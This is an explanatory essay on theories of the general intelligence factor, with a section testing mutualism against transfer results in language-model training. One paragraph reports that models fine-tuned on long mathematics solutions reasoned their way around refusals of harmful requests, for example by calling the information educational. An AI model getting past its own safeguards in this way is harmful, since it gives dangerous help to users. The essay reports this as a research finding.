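Suppose *c* is 0.25 and two children both have a limit of 10 for reasoning, but their limits for vocabulary are 12 and 8. The first child ends with 15.5 in vocabulary and 13.9 in reasoning, and the second ends with 11.2 in vocabulary and 12.8 in reasoning. The first child reasons better only because of the larger vocabulary. If the two limits are independent and vary equally across a population, the two abilities correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²), or 0.47.

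People can also reach the same general score for different reasons. One may have an exceptionally high limit for memory, another for language, and a third may have no low limits. So a researcher would not find one thing that all able people share, even though people's scores would yield a clear general factor.

Mutualism does not require every ability to help every other. Becoming an expert at chess, for instance, takes time away from other skills. When van der Maas and colleagues made about a fifth of the simulated couplings between abilities negative, the average correlation stayed roughly the same, but individual correlations varied more.

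The equation also fits some facts about development. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study that found essentially no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and at age 18. In the model, a toddler's scores depend mostly on starting levels and growth rates, and the limits on each ability matter only later. If genes act mainly on the limits, the heritability of *g* will rise with age, as it does in twin studies. Different genes could affect each limit, so *g* could be highly heritable without any genes for general ability. But these facts don't favour mutualism over a common cause. When the researchers removed the couplings and made the limits correlate instead, early scores predicted adult scores just as poorly.

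### Testing vocabulary and reasoning over time

A more direct test is to follow people as they develop. If vocabulary helps reasoning, people who start with larger vocabularies should gain more in reasoning than others with the same reasoning score, and the reverse should hold for vocabulary. Psychologists estimate both effects with

gain in reasoning = β × (initial reasoning) + γ × (initial vocabulary)

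and a matching equation for vocabulary. The coefficient γ measures the coupling. β is usually negative, partly because people with high scores have less room to improve.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. The coupling from vocabulary to gains in reasoning was 0.20. This means that among people who began with the same reasoning score, those one standard deviation higher in vocabulary gained more in reasoning, by about a fifth of the standard deviation of the gains. The coupling from reasoning to gains in vocabulary was 0.14.

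Kievit and colleagues compared the mutualism model with two others. In the *g* model, one general ability grows and both test scores rise with it. In investment theory, people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge, but knowledge doesn't improve reasoning. On a standard index of misfit, where values below 0.05 are good and those above 0.08 are poor, the value was 0.107 for the *g* model, 0.099 for investment theory and 0.000 for mutualism.

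The size of mutualism's advantage depends on how the researchers set up the *g* model. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complex models, mutualism scored 28.9 points better than the original *g* model. By a standard conversion, that is odds of about two million to one in favour of mutualism. When the researchers let age affect each test score directly as well as through *g*, the advantage fell to 7.1 points, or about 35 to one. They also acknowledge that a *g* model based on only two tests is simplistic.

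Random error in the tests could also produce some of the coupling. Among people with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have scored below their true reasoning ability by chance, because the two abilities correlate. On average they will do better next time, even if their reasoning hasn't changed. By my rough calculation, which is not in the paper, a reasoning test with a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.5 with vocabulary would show a coupling of about 0.15 if nobody's ability changed. The effect would be smaller in real data, because real gains add variance. But average scores in this sample rose by less than a fifth of a standard deviation on both tests, so random error could account for much of the change the researchers observed.

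### Stronger coupling in younger children

Kievit and colleagues predicted that the couplings would be stronger earlier in life, when abilities develop faster. They then obtained data on 227 children who had taken the same two tests at about 6, 7 and 8 years old. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports couplings from vocabulary to reasoning of 0.33 in the first year and 0.45 in the second, both significantly stronger than in the older sample. The couplings from reasoning to vocabulary, 0.22 and 0.28, were also stronger than in the older sample, but those differences could be due to chance.

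The study of children addressed two of the doubts about the earlier study. The researchers got almost the same results after adjusting for the tests' reliability, but their adjustment relied on how consistently people answer the questions within a single test, so it wouldn't remove the effect of a child having a bad day. They also simulated 1,000 data sets in which *g* drove both abilities, and their method correctly identified the *g* model in 999 of them. The method is therefore not biased towards mutualism when the alternative is a simple *g* model.

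Other researchers have found similar couplings. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* followed children with and without language disorder from age 7 to 13. It used a different reasoning test, in which children copy patterns with blocks. The couplings ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, and a model in which each ability helps the other fitted better than models in which only one helps the other.

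The largest data sets come from an online program for practising arithmetic. In *A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models*, Hofman, Kievit and colleagues (2024) analysed the progress of 11,980 children in counting and addition and of 12,368 in multiplication and division, at three points in a school year. They needed couplings between the skills to describe both data sets accurately. Even with these couplings in the model, children who improved more than expected in one skill also tended to improve more in the other. Either a common cause or the influence of unmeasured skills would explain this, so the researchers accept that both mutualism and a common cause may contribute.

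None of these studies changed children's vocabulary to see whether their reasoning changed too. Children with large vocabularies may have better schools or more attentive parents, which may also improve their reasoning. Vocabulary may also improve reasoning partly through other people. Kievit and colleagues suggest that teachers may notice a child's vocabulary and put the child in a harder class. That would still be mutualism in a broad sense, but reasoning would improve because of the teaching, not because the child knew more words.

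Studies don't always find that two abilities help each other. Kievit and colleagues cite one in which vocabulary predicted later gains in reading comprehension, but comprehension didn't predict gains in vocabulary. They think *g* and mutualism most likely operate together, with small early differences between children growing as abilities reinforce one another.

### Does the general factor grow stronger with age?

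If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping one another develop, the general factor should be weak in very young children and strengthen with age. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this in the scores of 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. He measured the general factor's strength as the share of variance in total scores that it explained. This share rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to be due to age groups having taken different numbers of subtests.

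Gignac concluded that the data had failed to confirm mutualism, though he cautioned that his study had important limitations. Two are clear from its design: it compared different people at each age instead of following the same people over time, and toddlers can't take the same tests as adults. Its youngest participants were 2½, so it would also have missed correlations that formed earlier. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months in which the correlations between tests were much lower than those usually found in older children.

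This defence requires the general factor to form very quickly. In the main simulation, which has 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05, correlations strengthen through most of development, contrary to what Gignac found. Van der Maas and colleagues show that raising the couplings to 0.065 removes this conflict, because the general factor then forms early and stays stable.

But that setting creates other problems they don't discuss. Each of the 16 abilities gets help from the other 15, so with equal couplings of strength *c*, the average ability ends at 1/(1 − 15*c*) times the average limit. With couplings of 0.05, this multiple is 4 and the abilities correlate at about 0.5, but with couplings of 0.065, it is 40 and they correlate at about 0.99. At 0.067, growth would never stop. Real tests could still correlate at only 0.5, but then about half the variance in each test would have to come from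 luck or from skills outside the model. Gignac's result therefore remains a difficulty for the simple form of mutualism, though a model with varied couplings or slightly correlated limits might fit better.

Gignac also argued that if abilities help one another develop, broad abilities should still have correlations with one another after researchers remove *g*, but he found none in several data sets. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* cites a rebuttal by van der Maas and Kan, who deny that mutualism predicts such correlations. The simplest case supports their view, because if all abilities help one another equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor, and removing *g* leaves none.

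### Why doesn't training spread?

Mutualism has the most difficulty explaining the results of training. People who practise working-memory tasks usually get better at those tasks and very similar ones, but they show little or no gain in reasoning compared with people who spent the same time on another activity. Chess and music lessons show much the same pattern, and their apparent benefits for other abilities shrink or vanish in the better-controlled studies. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* accepts that transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities.

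But under mutualism, weak couplings are enough to make abilities correlate. With 16 equally coupled abilities, as calculated earlier, training one improves each of the others by only about a sixth as much. If training improved working memory by half a standard deviation, reasoning would improve by about 0.08 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, or somewhat fewer if researchers adjusted for scores before training. Few trials are nearly that large, so a single trial that finds no improvement in untrained abilities is only weak evidence against mutualism. Pooling many trials makes small effects easier to detect, however, so a pooled result close to zero is harder to dismiss.

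Training programmes may also be too short. Most last for weeks or months, while the studies of vocabulary and reasoning typically measured gains over a year or more. In the model, training may also fail because practice raises the current level of an ability without changing its limit. The ability will then drift back to where it was, and any help it gave the others will fade. If the limits are mainly biological, as van der Maas and colleagues suggest, we should expect this from most training. Failed training would then count against mutualism only if researchers could show that it had raised a limit, and nobody knows how to measure a limit.

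If abilities helped one another only in childhood, that would also explain why adults show so little transfer, but in the model's equation the couplings never end. If they stopped in adulthood, every ability would fall back to its own limit (from 12 to 3 on average in the main simulation) and the correlations would disappear. To avoid this, the model would also have to assume that people keep what they have learned after the help stops.

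Schooling is a better test than a short course because it lasts years and happens while abilities are developing. Psychologists can estimate its effect by comparing children schooled just before and after a change in the school-leaving age, or children whose birthdays fall on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. These studies generally find that an extra year of school raises intelligence test scores by a few points.

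Mutualism can explain why school achieves more than narrow training. In the simulation, raising one ability's limit by a unit adds 1.14 units to that ability and 0.19 to each of the others. Raising all 16 limits by a unit each adds 4 units to every ability, because each improvement reinforces the rest. But schools teach reading, arithmetic and problem-solving directly, so scores could rise on many tests even if these abilities didn't help one another. A more telling experiment would be to give some children several extra years of lessons in one subject and then test abilities those lessons didn't cover.

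### Networks of facts and procedures

The growth equation treats vocabulary or reasoning as a single quantity, but a child learns individual words and methods. In 2019 Savi, Marsman, van der Maas and Maris proposed wired intelligence, a model of these smaller pieces. In the model, which is described in *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021), each person has their own network of facts and procedures. Each item is either mastered or not, and two items can be connected only if both are mastered or both are not.

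For example, a child who has memorised the answer to one addition problem has an isolated item, which doesn't help with other problems. A child who has learned a general procedure for adding masters many problems together, and the model connects them. A faulty procedure likewise produces a connected group of problems that the child gets wrong.

These connections are enough to produce positive correlations. Suppose that half of all children have mastered each of two problems, and that the problems are connected in 40% of the children. Those children have mastered either both problems or neither. Among the other 60%, half have mastered both or neither by chance. Altogether, this is true of 70% of children, which gives a correlation of 0.4. A mathematical result from statistical physics guarantees that correlations are positive throughout such a network, however large.

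The model's main weakness is that it describes finished networks and not how they grow. Savi and colleagues acknowledge that adding and removing items over time could break the guarantee of positive correlations, and that their workarounds all have limitations. The model also implies that gaps between people widen as their networks grow, because people who know more learn more easily. The evidence for this is mixed, since some studies find that gaps narrow.

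*Towards a general modeling framework of resource competition in cognitive development* (2023) extends the original growth model so that abilities still help one another develop but also compete for limited resources such as time. The model still produces the positive manifold, along with distinct phases of development, developmental delays and the loss of acquired skills. Reproducing known patterns is only a modest test, because a model with enough adjustable parts can fit many of them.

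Competition for time may be another reason why training one ability so rarely improves others. A child who spends five hours a week on chess has five fewer hours for reading, sport or other games. Chess could improve the child's reasoning while the lost reading time held it back, and the two effects might cancel out. Researchers testing whether abilities help one another would therefore need to record what the training replaced as well as what it taught.

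## Does learning one skill improve others in AI training?

Training a language model on one skill often raises its scores on others, but the gains vary in size, some scores fall, and the same training can help one model and harm another. Experiments on neural networks can directly test mutualism, which predicts that training on either of two tasks will improve performance on the other.

### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

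Most of these experiments use either RL or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried each method on a copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They trained both copies only on the same mathematics problems. Each figure below is the average percentage score on four tests.

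| Type of test | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning (such as following instructions) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

The RL copy's 21-point gain in other reasoning comes mostly from one planning test, on which its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The SFT copy's score on that test rose to 68.6%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to teach that much planning. The base model probably had some of the ability already but didn't give its answers in the form the test required. On the other three tests, the average gain was 9.5 points for RL and 0.9 for SFT. The SFT copy also became much worse at following instructions, with its score falling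 from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the RL copy's score hardly changed.

Huan and colleagues concluded that gains from RL carry over to other subjects and gains from SFT often don't. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They used SFT to train the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they found much the same weakness. After eight passes, most of the scores that had dipped were above their starting level, with gains of 17.6 points in programming, 19.2 in graduate-level science and 4.7 in following instructions. SFT also did better than RL on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same problems and the same number of updates, though the researchers didn't equalise the amount of computation.

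Mathematics itself may not have produced these gains, because the worked solutions came from a stronger model, and the trained model could have copied its habits of checking and backtracking. Ren and colleagues found good evidence for this explanation by training another copy on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The game needs only simple arithmetic, but the solutions are full of trial and error. This copy's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on the AIME competition, from 44.1% to 53.0% in science and from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming. By contrast, training on 20,000 short human solutions of mixed quality to real mathematics problems lowered the programming score by 17 points. A way of working seems to carry over to other subjects more than knowledge of mathematics does.

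The effect of training on other skills depends on the model as well as the method. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made Gemma worse at every other task tested. Qwen also lost a lot of its earlier ability after SFT, yet it beat the RL-trained Qwen models on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. The researchers point out that the worked solutions used for SFT came from another Qwen model, so their style probably suited Qwen better.

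### A coupling matrix for three skills

The closest counterpart of the matrix *M* is a table of how each kind of training changes each skill. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
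|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Programming | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |

Training on mathematics seems to improve puzzle solving and vice versa, while training on mathematics slightly worsens programming and vice versa. It is suspicious, though, that training on programming raised puzzle scores twice as much as it raised programming scores.

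The puzzle average combines two tests. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, the untrained model scored 0.27%, and training on any one of the three subjects raised the score to between 18% and 35%. A version of the model that had already been through SFT scored 31.5% without any RL. A copy trained on puzzles scored 30.7% with the prompt format from its training but only 0.6% with another format. So training on programming probably taught the model how to present an answer. On the other test, which involves working out which speakers are lying, training on programming lowered the score from 17.9% to 13.9%. Training on mathematics raised it to 26.4%, so the gain from mathematics looks more like real transfer.

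Whether training on one skill helps or hurts another can depend on the starting model. Training on programming lowered the base model's score on a 500-problem version of MATH by 5.6 points but raised the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version's score by 3.0 points.

The effects don't add up either. Training the base model on mathematics and puzzles together lowered its programming score by 22.6 points, although mathematics alone lowered it by only 3.2 and puzzles alone raised it by 3.9. This contradicts the growth equation's assumption that each ability's help is a fixed amount added to the help from the others. When Li and colleagues added programming problems to the training mixture, the loss disappeared.

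### Why some skills spread further than others

A training step shifts the network's weights in whatever direction improves performance on the current task. The gradient lists how strongly the error on a task responds to a small change in each weight. If *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients for two tasks, one small step of training on A has this effect on B:

change in error on B ≈ −(step size) × (*g*_A · *g*_B)

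The dot product *g*_A · *g*_B is positive when learning the two tasks requires similar changes to the weights and negative when it requires opposite ones. Its value doesn't depend on the order of the tasks, so if a single small step of this kind on task A helps task B, a step on B also helps A, and the same is true of harm. Over thousands of steps, the effects may not be mutual, because the gradients change as the network learns.

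In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured these gradients in small models during RL on six subjects. The gradients for mathematics and programming aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those for the other subjects, and most weakly with each other. The researchers suggest that the base models had already seen so much mathematics and code that further training improved only specialised skills. Transfer between subjects varied accordingly. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training on questions about tables raised scores for simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0.

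*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in larger models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on problems of those kinds. The researchers think that pretraining had covered the first three subjects well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out that knowledge. Even within mathematics and programming, scores rose less on harder tests than on easier ones.

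Transfer can fail between skills that seem almost identical. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) tested a model in Go, PHP or Ruby after RL on competition problems in one programming language. Training in the target language improved performance steadily, but training in a different language gave limited gains on average and sometimes made the model worse. This suggests that RL did not mainly teach the model to devise better algorithms, because an algorithm doesn't depend on the language.

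### Did the model learn a skill or already have it?

A higher score after training can mean that the model acquired a general skill, or that training drew out an ability it already had from pretraining. Several results favour the second explanation. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points in mathematics whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. Casual conversation can't teach much mathematics, so the gain there probably drew on what the model had learned in pretraining.

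Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. Part of its later gain must therefore have come from learning to give a usable answer. Learning to answer in the right format removes an obstacle that many tests share, so it is more like a common cause than mutualism, in which one ability helps another to grow.

Researchers try to separate the two explanations by letting the model attempt each problem many times. Pass@*k* is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, then

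pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that RL only makes a model's existing solutions more likely. If so, the trained model should do better on the first attempt, but the base model should catch up when both get many attempts. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. The paper warns, though, that pass@*k*, the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts, is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

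*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The set is small and the problems are easy, so the result is weak evidence about research-level mathematics.

Training on one skill sometimes improves another even when the model gets many attempts both before and after training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report that RL on mathematics raised the Qwen model's pass@1024 on a task called BoxNet from 34% to 51%, although its pass@1024 on mathematics tests mostly fell. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model, given repeated attempts, could solve more hard mathematics problems after post-training that included puzzles but no mathematics.

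But higher coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned anything new. If RL raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1024 goes from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already produce the solution. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. It used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 afterwards. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 attempts are too few to be sure, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in any of them.

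They also built a mathematical model in which RL changes how often the network uses each strategy but adds no new ones. In the limiting case, the network keeps only the strategies that worked best on similar training problems, in their original relative proportions. Suppose a base model tries exhaustive search on 50% of attempts, algebra on 30% and a quick estimate on 20%, and that training rewards search and algebra equally and estimates less. Algebra's share rises to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, and the estimate disappears. The network then does better on new problems that need algebra (transfer) and fails on those that need an estimate (forgetting).

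RL does seem able to extend what a model can do under the right conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes from controlled experiments that RL raises pass@128 only if pretraining covered the task lightly and the training problems are just beyond what the model can already do. The effect also depends on whether SFT comes first. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL after SFT raised pass@1 on school arithmetic but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both.

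### Couplings in pretraining

Training on code can lower a model's performance in mathematics, although many developers believe it improves reasoning in general. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without programs. Including programs lowered performance on mathematics benchmarks by 14.38% overall, with the largest losses on difficult problems. In a similar experiment, including mathematical text raised performance in competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered it on tests of reasoning about code by up to 17.30%.

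Earlier studies had found that training on code helps. In one, Aryabumi and colleagues got the best overall results when about a quarter of the training text was code. Zhao and colleagues think the benefit came from text that mixes code with explanations. They kept such text in both versions of their own corpus and removed only bare programs from one.

They call such trade-offs "negative coupling", but the experiment doesn't show that training on code damages mathematical ability. The total amount of text was fixed, so the version without code contained more of everything else, including mathematics. The 14% loss is the effect of replacing some of that other text with code.

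The effect of code also varies between similar tests. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine pretraining mixtures in which code made up 25%, 35% or 45% of the text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of code correlated with scores on three language-understanding tests of the same type at −0.68, −0.53 and 0.25. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, and only the first narrowly does.

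Closely related kinds of text can complement each other. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), a model with 150 million parameters learned from mixtures of mathematical web pages and worked reasoning problems. Its prediction error was lowest when the reasoning problems made up 20% of the text, and higher with either kind of text alone.

Such effects are difficult to measure even within a single task. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of the pretraining text and found that adding examples of a task had a detectable effect on performance at that task in only 14 of 27 cases. The kinds of task that models learned most readily were not the ones that helped most with programming.

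The most complete matrix, from *ATLAS* (2025), estimates how much training on each of 38 human languages helps or hinders each of the others. The project included 774 experiments on models of up to 2 billion parameters. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) combined such effects into one number for each mixture of languages. For English, French, German and Korean, that number accounted for 98.5% to 99.8% of the variation in prediction error. Fixed couplings therefore seem to describe languages much better than they describe the three skills Li and colleagues studied. Languages may be an unusually favourable case, though, because texts in different languages often describe the same facts.

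### Forgetting and interference

Interference is worst when a network has little capacity. *ATLAS* models the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to the training text can make a small model worse at each one. Small models also benefit less from training in other skills. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen models of four sizes on the same mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. The smaller model copied the length of the solutions without learning to reason well.

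Training mainly on hard problems can make a model more specialised. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored 5.9 points higher on the AIME mathematics test but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval's short programming exercises. The effect varied even between tests about tables, where the second copy scored 3.0 points lower on one and 3.5 points higher on another.

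Models can also forget in ways that benchmark accuracy doesn't show. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports that when models trained on mathematics were then trained with RL on programming, their accuracy in mathematics barely changed, but they all became worse at predicting general text.

After learning from long mathematics solutions, the models that Ren and colleagues trained complied with harmful requests more often, which may itself be a form of transfer. In 67% of their replies to such requests, they reasoned their way around a refusal, for example by calling the information educational, compared with 6% for the base model. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to persist until they found a way past an obstacle, and had come to treat refusing as another obstacle.

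### What negative couplings do to the correlations

Suppose that skill B helps skill A with strength *a*, that A helps B with strength *b*, and that the two start with independent, equally variable limits. The mutualism equations then give a correlation of

*r* = (*a* + *b*)/√[(1 + *a*²)(1 + *b*²)]

In the earlier example, two couplings of 0.25 gave vocabulary and reasoning a correlation of 0.47. Two couplings of −0.25 would give −0.47, and one of each would give zero. Finding that learning mathematics improves programming is therefore not enough to predict a positive correlation, because learning programming may harm mathematics by as much.

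Two skills that slightly weaken each other can still correlate positively if both benefit from a third skill, such as following instructions. If the two weaken each other with a strength of 0.05, they correlate at −0.10. If the third skill also benefits both with a strength of 0.5, their correlation becomes +0.10. This is why the simulation by van der Maas and colleagues still produced a general factor even though about a fifth of its couplings were negative.

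### From one network to many

Transfer between skills inside a network doesn't by itself make scores correlate across models. Some models must also get more mathematics training than others, or gain more from it, just as a common cause must vary across models to produce a correlation.

Li and colleagues trained copies of one model on every combination of the three subjects, from none to all three, which allows a rough test. The eight copies differ only in their RL. The paper does not report correlations between the subjects, but they can be calculated from its published averages. They are 0.25 for mathematics and puzzles, −0.38 for mathematics and programming, and −0.08 for programming and puzzles. Much of the negative correlation comes from the copy whose programming collapsed. Without it, the three correlations average about 0.19, far below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found across language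 models in general. Eight copies are very few, but the result suggests that differences in specialised training produce much weaker correlations than differences in size and pretraining do.

Size may nevertheless raise many abilities together partly through transfer. The mutualism equations give everyone the same couplings between abilities, but in Ren and colleagues' experiment the largest model carried what it learned from mathematics into other subjects and the smallest did not. Models of different sizes with identical training would then end up further apart in every subject, and their scores would correlate, with size as the common cause.

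## Sampling: tests that draw on overlapping processes

According to the sampling account, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes. In 1916 Thomson used dice to show that such overlap can look like a general factor, but he didn't say which elements overlap in a real mind. In *Process Overlap Theory*, the psychologists Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed that the most important ones are the processes people use to control their attention.

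### Thomson's bonds

Thomson assumed that the mind contains a very large number of elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In the simplest version, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every bond is equally likely to be sampled.

As shown earlier, a test that uses a random fraction *p* of the bonds has a loading of √*p* on the general factor. By the same dice formula, √*p* is also the test's correlation with the sum of all the bonds in the mind. The general factor is therefore that sum, and each test measures a portion of it. Thomson saw it this way himself. Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in their commentary *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, quote him as writing in 1939 that Spearman's theory makes *g* a part of the test, whereas his own makes the test a part of *g*. They also agree with the psychologist Cyril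 Burt, who replied that a uniform pool of bonds is a single factor under another name, just as a bushel of wheat is still a bushel when described as grains.

Most psychologists came to prefer Spearman's view, but Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived Thomson's model in 2009. They showed how to fit it to real test scores and how to define a person's mental capacity as their number of bonds. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, credit this work with renewing interest in sampling but point out that it still doesn't connect bonds to psychological processes. Without that connection, nobody can predict which tests will overlap. Random sampling also fails to explain why tests form groups such as verbal and spatial ability. Thomson had suggested an answer in 1939, when he wrote that education and experience organise the bonds into pools, but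 that answer abandons random sampling.

### When unlike tests correlate strongly

If tests sample bonds at random, a test's correlations with other tests depend only on how many bonds it uses. Kovacs and Conway discuss several findings that don't fit this. Some tests that seem to measure something narrow have high loadings on *g*. Searching a display for a target and searching memory for one seem unrelated, yet scores on the two tasks correlate strongly. Repeating digits in the order given and repeating them backwards seem nearly the same, yet scores on those tasks correlate only modestly.

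If tests sample the mind's bonds at random, two equally broad tests can correlate at 0.9 only if each uses 90% of the bonds. Each would then correlate at 0.67 with any test that used half of the bonds. Simple search tasks are unlikely to use so much of the mind.

Defenders of sampling can fairly reply that the overlap need not be random, and that a test's appearance is a poor guide to the processes it draws on. But if researchers infer the overlap from the correlations, no correlation could count against sampling, so they need to identify the shared processes in some other way.

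Kovacs and Conway propose that both search tasks depend heavily on the control of attention. Repeating digits forwards mostly requires storing them, but reversing them also requires rearranging them in mind.

They give a similar answer to Jensen and Eysenck's objection about injuries that impair only one ability. On the new account, how many abilities an injury impairs depends on whether it affects the brain areas that control attention, not on how much tissue is lost. In one study they cite, damage to certain frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ, while the same amount of damage elsewhere predicted a loss of 1 point.

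### Executive processes

Executive processes direct other mental work. They include holding a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious but wrong response. Specialised processes deal with a particular kind of material, such as words or shapes.

Kovacs and Conway give the example of a number series, 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the choices for the next number. Most people immediately think of 16, which isn't one of the choices. They have to drop the idea of doubling and notice that the gaps grow by two, which gives 14. The arithmetic is easy, so the main difficulty is giving up the first answer. A shape puzzle or a verbal analogy may require the same kind of restraint.

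In an experiment by the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues, participants watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read aloud the letters from one stream. Late in each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right-hand stream from then on, and a minus sign meant the left-hand one. Almost everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 ignored the sign, and almost nobody above 100 did. The people who ignored it had lost track of the goal, even though they had understood the rule and could still repeat it at the end.

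Much of the other evidence comes from research on working memory, the system that keeps information available while a person is thinking about something else. In a reading-span test, people read sentences aloud and remember the last word of each. This is harder than remembering a plain list because the reading keeps interrupting their efforts to remember. Scores on verbal and spatial versions of such interrupted tests correlate more strongly with each other than scores on verbal and spatial tests of plain memory do. Kovacs and Conway infer that the interruption engages executive processes, which work on any kind of material.

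In this theory, there is no single executive ability. Scores on different executive tasks often correlate weakly, which suggests several separate processes. One pair of tests may share one of these processes and another pair a different one, so no single process has to be involved in every test.

### A formula in which the chances multiply

In Thomson's model the bonds add up, so a strength in one place can make up for a weakness anywhere else. Kovacs and Conway allow this only between processes of the same kind. Their formula for the chance that a person solves a particular test question can be written as

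*P* = ∏ₗ 1/(1 + e^(−*S*ₗ)), where *S*ₗ = Σₘ *a*ₗ(θₗₘ − *b*ₗ)

The letter *l* stands for a domain of processes, such as executive, verbal or spatial, and *m* for one process within it. θₗₘ is the person's level on that process, *b*ₗ is the question's difficulty in that domain, and *a*ₗ is how sharply the question separates people with different levels. The formula adds the processes within a domain (Σ), so a good one can offset a poor one. The sum, *S*ₗ, determines the person's chance of meeting the question's demands in that domain, and the chance is 50% when *S*ₗ is 0. The formula then multiplies the chances for all the domains (∏), because a person has to meet the demands in every domain to answer correctly.

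Suppose a woman takes a test of verbal analogies and a test of mental rotation, in which she has to imagine turning a shape. Each question needs two executive processes and two specialised ones, with every *a* equal to 1 and every *b* equal to 0. Her levels on the verbal processes are 2.5 and −0.5, which add up to 2 and give her an 88% chance of meeting the verbal demands. She has the same chance of meeting the spatial demands. But her level on both executive processes is −1, so they add up to −2 and she has only a 12% chance of meeting the executive demands.

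Her chance of solving either kind of question is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 10%. Even with perfect verbal and spatial skills, she would solve at most 12% of the questions on either test. If strengths could offset weaknesses across domains, her total would be 0 and she would solve half the questions.

| Executive total | Chance with weak specialised skills (total −2) | Chance with strong specialised skills (total +2) |
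|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 10% |
| +2 | 10% | 78% |

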